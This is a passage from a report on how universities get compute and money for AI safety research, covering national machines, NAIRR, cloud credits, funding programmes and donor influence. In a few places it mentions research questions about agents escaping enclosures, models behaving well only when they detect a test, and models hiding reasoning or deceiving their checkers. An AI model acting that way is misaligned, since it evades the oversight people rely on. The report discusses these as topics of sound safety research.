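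More compute is associated with more citations, but not strongly. Hao and colleagues found only a modest link between citations and the number of GPUs, and a stronger one between citations and the GPUs' total speed. Rich institutions have both fast chips and well-known professors, so neither link shows that the chips led to the citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers from leading language-processing conferences, reaches a sceptical conclusion about the same field.

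Researchers also do a good deal of waiting and sharing that averages don't show. Some of the researchers in the 2024 survey waited two or three days for a GPU, and longer before conference deadlines. In Australia, *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users, or about one for every three users. In Germany, 55 of 64 universities have their own cluster, but only 8 of 38 universities of applied sciences do, according to *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026). Ten of the country's 87 academic clusters are open only to particular research groups, and another twelve generally require a peer-reviewed proposal.

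### One university machine against the world

The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) at the University of Texas at Austin opened its Horizon supercomputer to its first users in November 2026. *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026) reports that it is the most powerful academic machine in the United States and has 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Its advertised speed for AI work is 20 exaFLOPS, or 20 billion billion calculations a second, at the precision developers commonly use for training.

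Stanford HAI measures the world's supply of AI chips in *H100-equivalents*, where one unit is the power of a single Nvidia H100, a slightly older GPU. Nvidia advertises an H100 at about 2 petaFLOPS on the same basis, and an exaFLOPS is 1,000 petaFLOPS:

Horizon = 20,000 petaFLOPS ÷ 2 petaFLOPS = 10,000 H100-equivalents

share of the world total = 10,000 ÷ 17.1 million = about 0.06%

The world total is an estimate for the end of 2025, based on company revenues and analysts' reports. Capacity had been growing 3.3-fold a year. If that growth continued, the total was near 50 million when Horizon opened, and Horizon's share was about 0.02%.

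Most of the world's AI chips don't do the kind of research universities do, and many are used to answer customers' questions, so these fractions are less discouraging than they sound. A more useful comparison is between Horizon and what a safety researcher might need, which varies greatly between projects.

A team might test a company's chatbot through an ordinary account by asking it 10,000 questions ten times each. If each exchange takes 2,000 *tokens* (short pieces of text, often parts of words), the test uses 200 million tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the test costs $2,000, and the team needs only a laptop to run it.

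Another team might want to study what happens inside a large open-weight model. According to Stanford HAI, the model sizes that developers report have stayed near one trillion parameters for three years. At the usual two bytes each, a trillion parameters fill 2,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes, so the team needs 25 of them to hold the model and perhaps 32 to leave room for experiments. Running 32 GPUs continuously for two months would take about 46,000 GPU-hours.

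A third team might train a model from scratch, so that it controls everything the model learns. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

calculations = 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴

Horizon's advertised 20 exaFLOPS assumes that its chips can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros. They usually can't do this in training, which leaves 10 exaFLOPS. Moving data also slows the machine down. If Horizon reaches 40% of the 10 exaFLOPS, this work would take about 18 days.

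| Project | What it needs | Time on the whole of Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Test a chatbot through an account | $2,000 of tokens and a laptop | None |
| Study the inside of a trillion-parameter model | 32 H100s for two months | About 5 hours |
| Train a 70-billion-parameter model | 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations | About 18 days |

The example leaves out failed attempts, which can easily double the cost. Testing also costs more when the model works as an agent. If an agent uses 5 million tokens on each of 500 tasks, the cost rises to $25,000, and the team may have to repeat the tasks for every new model.

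Even so, a shortage of compute mainly stops academics from training large models. By 2025, leading companies had reached runs roughly a hundred times the size of the one in the table, and a run that large would occupy all of Horizon for five years. The second project is modest for a national machine, but it needs eight times as many GPUs as a typical academic can use.

Academics can train small models themselves. Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, originally took 64 GPUs three days to train. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated from short test runs that four A100 GPUs could repeat the training in 18 days with better settings, or 41 days with standard ones. Two graphics cards costing about $4,000 in total would take 108 days. Models this small are good enough for studying some safety questions, such as whether removing certain documents from the training data stops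 a model from learning dangerous facts. But the same four A100s would need 170 days to train a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which is too long for most doctoral students to wait for one result.

### Public computers and their rules

Governments have mostly responded by building machines for academics to share. NSF paid for Horizon through a programme for its largest computers, and one of its advisers called the project the agency's "biggest-ever investment in computing infrastructure". Under TACC's *LCCF Allocations*, applicants for time on it must show a compelling problem in science or engineering that requires large-scale computing, and be ready to prove they can use the machine well. A team that wants to train a model would fit these rules better than one that wants 32 GPUs for two months, even if the smaller project is more useful to the public.

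The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is meant for a wider group. NSF launched a pilot version in January 2024 with other agencies and private partners. The pilot shares out time on existing university and government machines, along with credits and tools that companies contribute, and has no single large computer. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) lists the publicly supported machines, which have 1,360 H100-class chips in total. These machines also serve other users, so only part of that capacity is available to the pilot.

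Applying is fairly easy. Researchers based in the United States submit a proposal of up to three pages, which at least two reviewers judge on its fit with the programme's aims, its feasibility, the team's experience and the need for the resources. Applicants should hear back within three months. Those who succeed have a year to use the computing time and must make their results open, which protects them from a sponsor who wants to suppress a paper. People who only want to try something out can get a small allocation within two weeks.

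The NAIRR pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators by September 2026, when NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run the centre with TACC. It will maintain a national website, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply computers. But NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) bars spending the money on buying or running the computers that researchers use, so the award makes existing compute easier to find without adding to it. Congress had not yet authorised a full-scale NAIRR when NSF invited bids in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*.

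Shared machines don't automatically help the universities with the fewest resources. NSF's older sharing scheme, ACCESS, has served more than 2,000 institutions and offers small allocations quickly. But *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71% of users and three quarters of computing time on the national systems from 2014 to 2023. This may partly reflect where computing researchers work. Writing a good request also takes time and expert staff. The current ACCESS award ends in 2027.

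Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, is about half the size of Horizon. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation and cost the government £225 million, or about £41,000 per chip. Researchers around the country share it through the national AI Research Resource.

In New York, universities share a computer through Empire AI, a consortium supported by the state and private donors. The computer started with 96 H100 GPUs, CMSWire reported, and New York University researchers used it early on to detect deepfakes. Those GPUs are enough for three teams at a time to study a trillion-parameter model, but they would be poorly suited to training one.

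### What Switzerland built

Switzerland has gone further than most countries in letting academics train their own large model. ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the model, Apertus, in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. Both figures match those of the third project above.

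They could do this because the national centre's Alps machine has more than 10,000 H100-class chips. A country of about nine million people therefore has a machine roughly as powerful as Horizon. One respondent to the 2024 survey was already looking forward to using Alps, while a professor at an American liberal arts college reported having four graphics cards in a desktop computer.

Apertus is useful to safety researchers mainly because it is so open. Its developers published the parameters, the training code, copies of the model from different stages of training, and the tools to rebuild the training data from public sources. If the model gives dangerous medical advice, a researcher can search the data for documents that give the same advice and check earlier copies of the model to see when it first appeared. She can't do that with an ordinary open-weight model, because the company usually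 publishes only the finished parameters.

The project also serves Switzerland's national interests, since Swiss firms and hospitals can use Apertus without depending on a foreign supplier. The government wanted independence from foreign technology, and critics of AI can also use what it paid for.

Stanford HAI's list of notable models for 2025 credits Europe with two, one French and one British, so the Swiss model Apertus apparently did not make it. Apertus is a good example of why the list is a poor guide to academic work. A model can perform well below the best and still be much better for finding out where a fault came from.

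### Do the rules favour national priorities over safety?

In its first call for projects, in 2024, the NAIRR Pilot gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", with examples such as testing AI systems, making models easier to interpret and defending them against attack. Work on health or the environment came second. Besiroglu and colleagues had recommended similar priorities.

The priority lasted only a few months. The call that opened in May 2024 had 13 focus areas, and safety shared one of them with reliability, security and privacy, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. President Biden was still in office, so the Trump administration didn't cause this change. By January 2026, Dahan's slides listed six areas. The first combined "interpretability, security and trust" with AI methods for scientific discovery, and the word "safety" no longer appeared.

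Official language has meanwhile moved towards the competitiveness mandate. In 2025, NSF described NAIRR as a partnership to speed up AI innovation and "national competitiveness". Ashley Atkins, the new operations centre's deputy director, said it was specifically aligned with the Genesis Mission. Universities also advertise their machines this way. UT News (2025) said the chips for Horizon would support "America's technological dominance". Texas A&M Stories' *Texas A&M supercomputer named most powerful among US universities* (2026) promoted VISION partly for national security innovation.

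Whatever the press releases emphasise, a researcher who wants to look for hidden faults in an open-weight model can still apply to NAIRR under its first focus area. The programme gives testing existing models for "capabilities, security, and trust" as an example of a suitable project. Much of what replaced safety at the top of the list, including cancer treatment, farming and education, was also not about beating rivals.

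The rules no longer favour safety projects, though they don't exclude them. These projects now compete with many popular subjects for the same GPUs, and reviewers look for near-term progress, which, like payment by milestone, is a poor fit for an open-ended search for faults. NAIRR publishes the projects it supports, so sorting them by subject and year could settle much of this question, although it would miss people who never applied.

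### Cloud credits and donated chips

Companies give academics compute mainly by offering *cloud credits*, which are vouchers for time on the company's own machines, or by donating GPUs that the university keeps. Both can be cheap for the company. A voucher, for example, costs it less than the list price, particularly if the machines would otherwise sit idle. Either can determine which projects a group with four GPUs is able to run.

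Companies often reserve the computing power they offer academics for subjects they favor. In 2025 Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million of credits through NAIRR for drug discovery, new materials and chip design, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*. Nvidia gives academics up to 30,000 hours on H100 GPUs, or hardware instead, in fields such as robotics, driverless cars and mobile networks, according to Granted AI's *AI Compute Grants in 2026*. That is enough to run four GPUs continuously for ten months. These subjects are worthwhile, but a professor who wants to test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice would have to find computing power elsewhere.

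Credits can also become unavailable. In December 2024, the San Diego Supercomputer Center won an NSF grant to help NAIRR researchers use Nvidia's cloud service (UC San Diego, *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research*). Thirteen months later, Dahan listed that service and Amazon's and Google's clouds as "On Pause". Whatever the reason, a researcher who had planned her next project around one of them had to find computing power elsewhere.

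A group that has spent a year on one company's cloud may find it hard to move, because it has its data there, has written its software for that system and has students who know how to use it. When the credits run out, the easiest choice is to start paying. Researchers also get used to particular chips, and all ten of the most common GPU types in the papers that Hao and colleagues studied came from Nvidia. A donated GPU is safer than a credit because the donor can't switch it off, but it will be out of date within several years, and the university may then hope for another gift.

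The donors also have money in the companies that safety researchers most want to test. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A team that uses Amazon's credits to look for faults in Anthropic's models depends on a company that would lose money if the team found a serious fault. Even if Amazon doesn't interfere, by the tests of independence the team has a conflict of interest that it wouldn't have on a public machine.

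Every organisation that supplies resources to NAIRR, companies included, has a representative on the committee that matches projects with resources. Applicants who ask only for government-funded machines can have their proposals hidden from the private partners. This protection is sensible but partial, because it doesn't cover projects that need a company's own service. OpenAI and Anthropic both supply NAIRR with access to their models, so a researcher who asks for that access in order to criticise the companies may have to show them her plan first.

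A university that buys its own cluster may still be influenced by companies. BCG, a consulting firm, advises universities that compute "enables corporate partnerships", which then pay for more research. That is probably true, but a university that justifies a new cluster by the partners it will attract has a reason to give those partners' projects priority.

### What open-weight models can replace

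Open-weight models are the best answer to most of these worries. The strongest are now only months behind the best closed models. A researcher who has downloaded one can publish results that embarrass its developer without losing access to it. Other researchers can repeat her work on the same model years later.

Open-weight models also make a small budget go much further. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at full precision, so it fits on two 80-gigabyte GPUs. A compressed copy can fit on one. Four GPUs are enough to run the model, read its internal activity and often retrain part of it. Academics have taken advantage of this, and Meta's Llama was the most used family of models in Hao and colleagues' papers.

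The low number of academic models matters much less than it would if every group had to train its own, because researchers can study models trained by others. Faults common to most language models, such as inventing facts or agreeing too readily with the user, are about as easy to study in a company's model as in a university's.

Academics still depend on companies to keep releasing such models, and a company can stop at any time. It can't withdraw the old ones, but studying them soon reveals little about what the public is using. Apertus and the Olmo models from Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, give universities some protection if companies stop.

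Outside researchers still cannot answer many questions about where a model's behaviour comes from. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, developers released four with open-source training code and withheld the code for 80. If a model hides its reasoning from users, researchers with only its parameters can study how it does so, but they will struggle to tell whether the cause was the text used in initial training, a reward in later training or something the company tried but did not disclose.

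Fully open models help with this, but they are less capable. Stanford HAI says that Olmo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, performs comparably to xAI's far larger Grok 4 on several tests, including a mathematics competition for American school pupils. In its chart for that competition, however, Olmo 3 scores about 78% and Grok 4 about 93%. Olmo's score is impressive for its size, but a researcher couldn't safely assume that the two models would behave alike on a harder task, such as deceiving a person who is checking their work.

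The lag of some months between closed and open models also matters when a new danger appears. If a closed model is the first that can plan a serious cyberattack by itself, academics without access to it can't study that ability until open models catch up, and by then the public may have been exposed to it for half a year. Academics also need access to the closed product to test how well a company's own filters and monitoring work, because those run on the company's computers and can't be studied through an open-weight model.

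The last difficulty is testing at scale. A university group can invent a method for training a model to be honest and test it on a model with a billion parameters in less than three weeks. But the group will usually need to borrow machines from a company or a government to find out whether the method still works on one a thousand times larger.

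## How much AI safety research do universities do, and who pays for it?

Universities almost certainly publish most of the world's research on AI safety, although researchers cite papers from a handful of companies far more often. How much they publish depends on what counts as safety. One count includes about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Another includes 215 safety papers at the three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2023.

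### What counts as safety?

Few counts of AI safety research include everyone who could reasonably say they work on it. For example, several professors might study the same medical chatbot. An alignment researcher tries to make it pursue the goals that people intend. A robustness researcher checks whether it still gives good answers when somebody tampers with the question, and an interpretability researcher looks inside the model for the cause of a strange answer. A misuse researcher tests whether it would help someone poison another person. A fairness researcher checks whether it treats women's pain as seriously as men's, and a governance researcher asks who should pay when it harms a patient.

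The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses one of the broadest definitions of AI safety research. It counts research on making AI systems work in the real world with "minimal adverse side effects". This includes alignment, robustness, explainability and bias, but excludes most research on policy and privacy. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* is the source of the 45,000-article figure and puts safety at about 2% of all AI research.

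*How much of ML research is about AI safety* uses a narrower definition, which excludes papers on fairness, truthfulness and ordinary reliability. A language model classified all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences, from their titles and abstracts. Safety papers made up 0.9% of those from 2019 to 2023. ETO's total is much larger mainly because it searches a vast archive rather than three conferences, and the shares differ only by a factor of about two.

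Applying different definitions of safety to the same papers better shows how much the definition matters. The 2,328 safety papers in the conference count are sorted by subject, so readers can exclude any subjects they don't consider safety.

| What counts as safety | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the conference count | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| The same, without research on attacking models or resisting attacks | 1,744 | 3.1% |
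| Only research on giving models the intended goals and supervising them | 722 | 1.3% |

A person could honestly choose any of these rows. NSF left defence against attackers out of its safety programme in 2023, while it is one of three main subjects in the American military's newest programme.

A subject can also stop counting as safety research because it becomes widely used. Safety researchers did much of the early work on *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds 25 papers on the method in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time it had become a standard way to build chatbots. A count that includes all 1,777 papers would show much more safety research than one that treats the method as ordinary engineering.

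Safety research has grown quickly by any of these definitions. Its share of conference papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026, when the two conferences held so far accepted 999 safety papers. Some of the growth may be relabelling, because the language model classified papers using only their titles and abstracts. A researcher who would have called her paper "robust classification" in 2019 now has good reasons to put "safety" in the abstract.

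### Universities, companies and nonprofits

On a broad count, universities publish far more AI safety research than companies do. ETO's *AI safety* ranks organisations by the number of safety articles they published from 2019 to 2024. Seven of the top ten are universities, led by Carnegie Mellon with 646 articles and Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588, and two are companies. Researchers at the ten most productive companies contributed to at most 1,800 articles, or about 3% of the total. The companies' true share is higher, because many articles do not list authors' employers, but it would have to be many times higher to match the universities'.

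*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. The universities published 795 papers on safety and reliability, and the companies published 383. But with credit for joint papers divided, safety made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16%, compared with 12% at the universities).

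The companies produced 30% of the generative AI papers in the sample and received 60% of the citations. In safety research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. Strauss and colleagues may have understated the gap, because their data seem to omit an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. But citations are a poor measure of safety research. That OpenAI paper, for example, describes how to train a model to follow instructions, so people who build chatbots cite it whether or not they care about safety.

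Nonprofits' share of the research is harder to measure. In the conference count, MATS, a programme that pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors, led 48 safety papers, more than any other organisation on a list of specialist safety groups and companies. Authors from Google DeepMind appeared on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together, the three companies had authors on at most a tenth of the papers. The list leaves out ordinary university departments, so it can't give the exact split between universities, companies and nonprofits.

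Published papers also leave out much of the safety research that companies do. A company may test a model for months and release only a short summary, or nothing. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's published research fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite reports that the company was withholding some research for competitive reasons. Universities probably keep less of their safety work private, because unpublished work does little for a professor's career.

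Universities and companies study somewhat different problems. In the same sample, universities published 53 papers on misinformation and companies published 8, although universities published only a little more than twice as many papers overall. The gap was similar for medical uses. Strauss and colleagues say that only academics now give research on bias serious attention. They found these papers by searching for keywords, so the counts are rough. Only 6% of the universities' generative AI papers dealt with any of the high-risk uses and harms in the search, compared with 4% of the companies'.

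Researchers who study bias and researchers who study alignment rarely build on each other's work. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2026) mapped the links between more than 6,000 papers and found that 5% of papers accounted for over 85% of the connections between the two fields. A foundation's funding for "AI safety" may therefore reach only one of these groups.

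### Public money for safety

The main American programme for academics, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), lasted two years and planned to award $10 million a year in 2023 and 2024. Proposals had to define safety precisely and show, by mathematics or experiment, how far a system achieved it. In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, all at universities. Only two of the project summaries focus on AI that generates text or other content. Most of the rest concern robots, self-driving cars, power grids and similar systems, which fit ETO's definition well but are less relevant to worries about chatbots.

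Open Philanthropy, a private grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned funding. The last deadline passed in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call.

The closest replacement is AI Forge, which carries out the Action Plan's proposal for a military-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA and NSF developed it with CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) asks universities to work out, for example, why an AI agent failed after hundreds of steps, how to build an enclosure that an agent can't escape, and how to test an agent that behaves well only because it has noticed the test. These are good safety questions, and the answers would be useful far beyond the armed forces.

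Professors had little part in choosing AI Forge's research topics. Officials chose them at a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the AI chiefs of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge* tells companies that they can use the programme to "expand national security credibility" and to draw on university talent. So AI Forge will probably produce good research on whether a system obeys its operator, but a study of whether the operator is using the system to mislead the public would not fit the programme.

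DARPA also expects to limit key staff to American citizens and permanent residents, according to *AI Forge Program* (2026), its request for information from universities. This would exclude some researchers in a field that relies on foreign doctoral students. Universities must agree to share inventions with the other participants, preferably under open licences. Nearly 130 universities replied, although DARPA had warned them that it would show their responses to company representatives. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the page where universities can join, listed 129 institutions but no active projects.

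Britain has funded alignment research more directly. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a group of companies, foundations and other public bodies. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 applications, and 60 projects won grants. The institute said the next round would open in the summer. But in a later notice on *The Alignment Project*, it says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

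Like NSF's programme, this one funded researchers but left them unsure whether more money would follow. A three-year grant can pay for most of a doctorate, but a department won't create a permanent post in alignment without knowing whether there will be another funding call.

The UK government presented the project partly as a way to keep "Britain's competitive edge", arguing that companies will adopt AI faster if they trust it. In this case, the competitiveness mandate was one direct reason for funding safety research. UK AISI also made 20 smaller grants for research on protecting hospitals, financial markets and other systems that now rely on AI (*20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*).

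### Company and foundation money

OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the field needed "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". The arrangement was better than a direct grant because UK AISI, expert reviewers and a moderation board stood between the company and the researchers. But if OpenAI declined to contribute again, the fund would lose a fifth of its money and have to make fewer grants.

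Companies also contribute through the AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that supports the fund, lists the University of Toronto and the University of Illinois among the recipients in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Illinois is testing whether AI agents can carry out cyberattacks.

Nvidia has promised far more than any other company, though in computing time. In October 2026 it announced $250 million of computing power over five years for AI safety research in Britain, with Imperial College London among the beneficiaries (Carrillo, 2026, *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*). At an illustrative price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, $50 million a year would buy 20 million GPU-hours, enough for more than 400 studies of the internal workings of a trillion-parameter model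 if each needs 32 GPUs for two months.

Britain probably doesn't have enough safety researchers to run 400 such studies a year. Universities can't pay doctoral students with computing time, so they will need cash from somebody else to make full use of the gift. Nvidia also sells chips to the companies whose models the researchers will want to examine, although it has less at stake in any one model than its developer does.

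Foundations outside the usual group of safety donors have started to fund related work. The Hewlett Foundation gave University of Virginia researchers $3.4 million to study whether a model's scores on biology tests predict what people can do with it in a real laboratory (UVA School of Data Science, *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*). The Mellon Foundation gave Emory University $1.8 million for ethical AI research, though such research counts as safety only under a broad definition (Emory News, *Mellon Foundation awards Emory $1.8 million to expand ethical AI research*, 2026).

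| Programme | Sponsor | Sum and dates | Share for universities | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF, with $5m from Open Philanthropy | $20m planned, 2023–24 | All of the first 11 projects | US universities and nonprofits only; no research on defence against attackers |
| AI Forge | DARPA and NSF | $750,000 to $3m or more per project, from 2026 | Universities lead every project | One year at most; limits on foreign staff; shared inventions |
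| Alignment Project | UK AISI and partners, including Schmidt Sciences, CIFAR and OpenAI | £27m, first awards from the 2025 call | Not all; nonprofits also won grants | £50,000 to £1m per project |
| Systemic Safety Grants | UK AISI | Up to £200,000 for each of 20 projects | Open to universities, firms and nonprofits | Must protect systems that society relies on |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute research | Canadian government, partly through CIFAR | Part of C$50m over five years from 2024 | Unclear | CIFAR runs part of the research |
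| AI Safety Fund | AI companies and philanthropists, through the Frontier Model Forum | Over $10m since late 2023 | Some | Competitive proposals |
| Nvidia's gift | Nvidia | $250m of computing time, 2026–31 | Some, including Imperial | British safety research; no cash |
| Hewlett grant | Hewlett Foundation | $3.4m, 2026 | All | AI and biosecurity |
| Mellon grant | Mellon Foundation | $1.8m, 2026 | All | Ethical AI |

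### How small is the total?

The cash programmes in the table with known totals add up to about $75 million, assuming $1.30 to the pound and the maximum award for every British systemic grant. That is less than $20 million a year from 2023 to 2026, and some of it went to nonprofits and firms. American universities alone spend about $4 billion a year on computer science research, roughly 200 times as much.

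This total is certainly too low because it leaves out AI Forge, the Canadian programme, and the grants that Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences make directly to universities. Schmidt Sciences is the research charity of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and his wife, Wendy. Even if the missing grants were worth four times as much as those included, dedicated safety funding would be only about 2.4% of what American universities spend on computer science.

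Governments spend much more on using AI for science. NSF put $83 million into a single programme of data systems for AI-driven research, more than all the cash counted above. The Genesis Mission supported 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

Nobody outside the companies knows what they spend on safety, and the companies would disagree about what to include. A hypothetical company with 100 safety researchers, each costing $1 million a year in pay and computing, would spend $100 million a year, more than five times the yearly average for all the cash programmes. Several companies could plausibly spend that much.

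With so little dedicated money, most academic safety research must rely on ordinary grants, teaching posts and doctoral scholarships. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 conferences whose full text was available, only 150 had a traceable link to a specialist safety group or funder. The search missed some links, perhaps a tenth of those with organisations, but most of the other 804 papers probably came from people with no dedicated safety funding. Cuts to general computer science budgets may therefore harm safety research more than the end of a safety programme would.

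### Do a few donors set the agenda?

Universities that avoid company money often turn to philanthropists, who can also decline to renew a grant. Researchers credited Open Philanthropy in 120 of the conference safety papers and the next most-credited philanthropic funder in 10. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Strauss and colleagues argue that worry about *existential risk*, the chance that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, has shaped research priorities at companies and later at universities. They say this worry draws attention away from harm that chatbots already cause and towards speculative disasters. If a young researcher wants to study biased hiring software but the largest donor in her field mostly worries about AI escaping human control, she has a reason to change her topic, or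 at least how she describes it, even if nobody tells her to.

Donors can also be investors in AI companies. Moskovitz and Schmidt both invested in Anthropic in 2021. A professor whose laboratory depends on either man's foundation therefore has a conflict of interest when she tests Anthropic's models, even though neither man needs the return and the foundation's staff may never think about the investment.

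Defenders of these donors reply that the donors paid for safety research when almost nobody else would. In 2019 the three conferences accepted 2,701 papers. Only 9 were about safety, and 5 of those had a link to a specialist safety organisation or funder. By 2026 the share of safety papers with such a link had fallen to 16%. This is roughly what we would expect if donors had started a field that other people then took up. But it's weak evidence that the donors caused the growth, because the number of safety papers rose most sharply after ChatGPT made the subject famous.

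The charge that one donor controls the field is more convincing for specialist institutes than for universities in general. Open Philanthropy's 120 papers are only about 5% of the safety papers in the conference count. The true share is higher, because the foundation has also been a major funder of organisations such as MATS, but it would have to be much higher to support the charge. The papers' subjects don't look like one donor's agenda either. The count includes 657 papers on interpretability but only 9 on control and 3 on biological weapons, both very important subjects to people worried about catastrophe.

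Strauss and colleagues also can't separate the influence of donors from that of commercial motives. Training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful to customers, so a company would probably fund alignment research even if it had no concern about existential risk. People on both sides of this argument depend on philanthropists. The Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the McGovern Foundation supported Strauss and colleagues' own study, though that doesn't make their criticism wrong.

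NSF's programme usefully protected against donor influence. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) were partners, but NSF barred their employees from joining any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators, and judged applications by its usual merit criteria. The donors helped choose the subject, but a professor didn't have to please them to win a grant. A greater variety of donors would help too, which is one reason the Hewlett and Mellon grants matter more than their size suggests.

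### When the university ends the work

A safety group can lose its place at a university even when donors are willing to fund it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, when very few academics took the risks of advanced AI seriously. Strauss and colleagues list it among the places that connected technical alignment research with formal ways of thinking about unlikely but enormous disasters. The institute attracted large donations, including from Open Philanthropy.

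The institute belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Oxford said that it regularly reviews how it organises research, and that people elsewhere in the university would probably continue the work. Anders Sandberg, who had worked at the institute for most of its life, described years of friction between a group that liked to move fast and a faculty with slow, rigid procedures. He wrote that it once took hundreds of emails to release a small grant that the donor and the university had already approved. He also thought the institute had put too little effort into its relationship with the faculty. The freeze began more than two years before the two events that led some outsiders to suspect that Oxford wanted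 to avoid embarrassment. The fall of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX damaged the *effective altruism* movement, with which the institute had close ties, and shortly afterwards, in January 2023, an old racist email of Bostrom's came to light.

Outside money gives researchers less security than it seems to. The Future of Humanity Institute had funders who liked its work, but Oxford, its host, could stop it from spending their money on new staff. There is no good evidence that Oxford objected to the institute's findings, so this was not a case of censorship. Academic freedom mainly protects what a professor may study and publish, and a university can usually still close an institute or let its fixed-term contracts run out. Funders can also change what an institute works on, as when the Alan Turing Institute had to change direction because its funder wanted something else.

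A research group whose university restricts its hiring can leave. The Centre for the Governance of AI began inside the Oxford institute, became an independent nonprofit in 2021 and continued after the institute closed. Its staff gave up the protection of Oxford's name in exchange for control over their own hiring. A group that wants to stay could ask its university, before accepting a large gift, for a written promise that the group can hire for the length of the grant.

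### Which safety questions suit universities?

Universities are best placed to study questions whose answers will still matter after current models have been replaced. *Securing America's Future in AI* (Gill, 2025) summarises the case for academic AI research made by members of the Computing Community Consortium, an American body that promotes long-term computing research. They argue that companies mostly improve their products, while academics can explore ideas with a five- to ten-year outlook. Itegbeyogene Patrick Ezekiel reports on the higher education site Wonkhe that industry leaders told a University College London researcher much the same.

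Some academics have admitted adjusting their work to suit companies, so the consortium also overstates its case when it claims that profit and stakeholders' interests do not drive academic research. But a professor with a permanent post can spend six years on a theory of when a model's training will go wrong, and few companies would wait that long. AI Forge's one-year limit on projects is therefore an odd fit for the universities it wants to attract, where a doctorate takes several times as long.

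Universities also have experts whom AI companies rarely employ. In the Alignment Project, economists at Yale and MIT are using the theory of incentives to design rules for AI systems whose goals may differ from their users' goals. The Virginia study of biology tests needs people who know what laboratory workers find difficult, because a model can answer every written question correctly and still fail to help a beginner grow a cell culture. A university already employs both computer scientists and biologists, so it can put them on the same project without hiring anyone new.

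Universities benefit the public most when they study harms that customers don't complain about, such as misinformation or worse advice for some groups of patients. Academics already do most of this research. Companies are much better placed to test new safety methods on their largest models or to learn from millions of conversations. Academics who leave that work to companies will have more time for questions that companies would rather not study.

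## Can university researchers get enough access to test leading AI models?

University researchers can test any AI model that the public can use, often for the price of an ordinary account. They usually can't look inside the best closed models, find out how companies trained them or read the results of the companies' own tests. They can download an open-weight model and look inside it, but they can't learn from that whether a newer, closed chatbot is safe.

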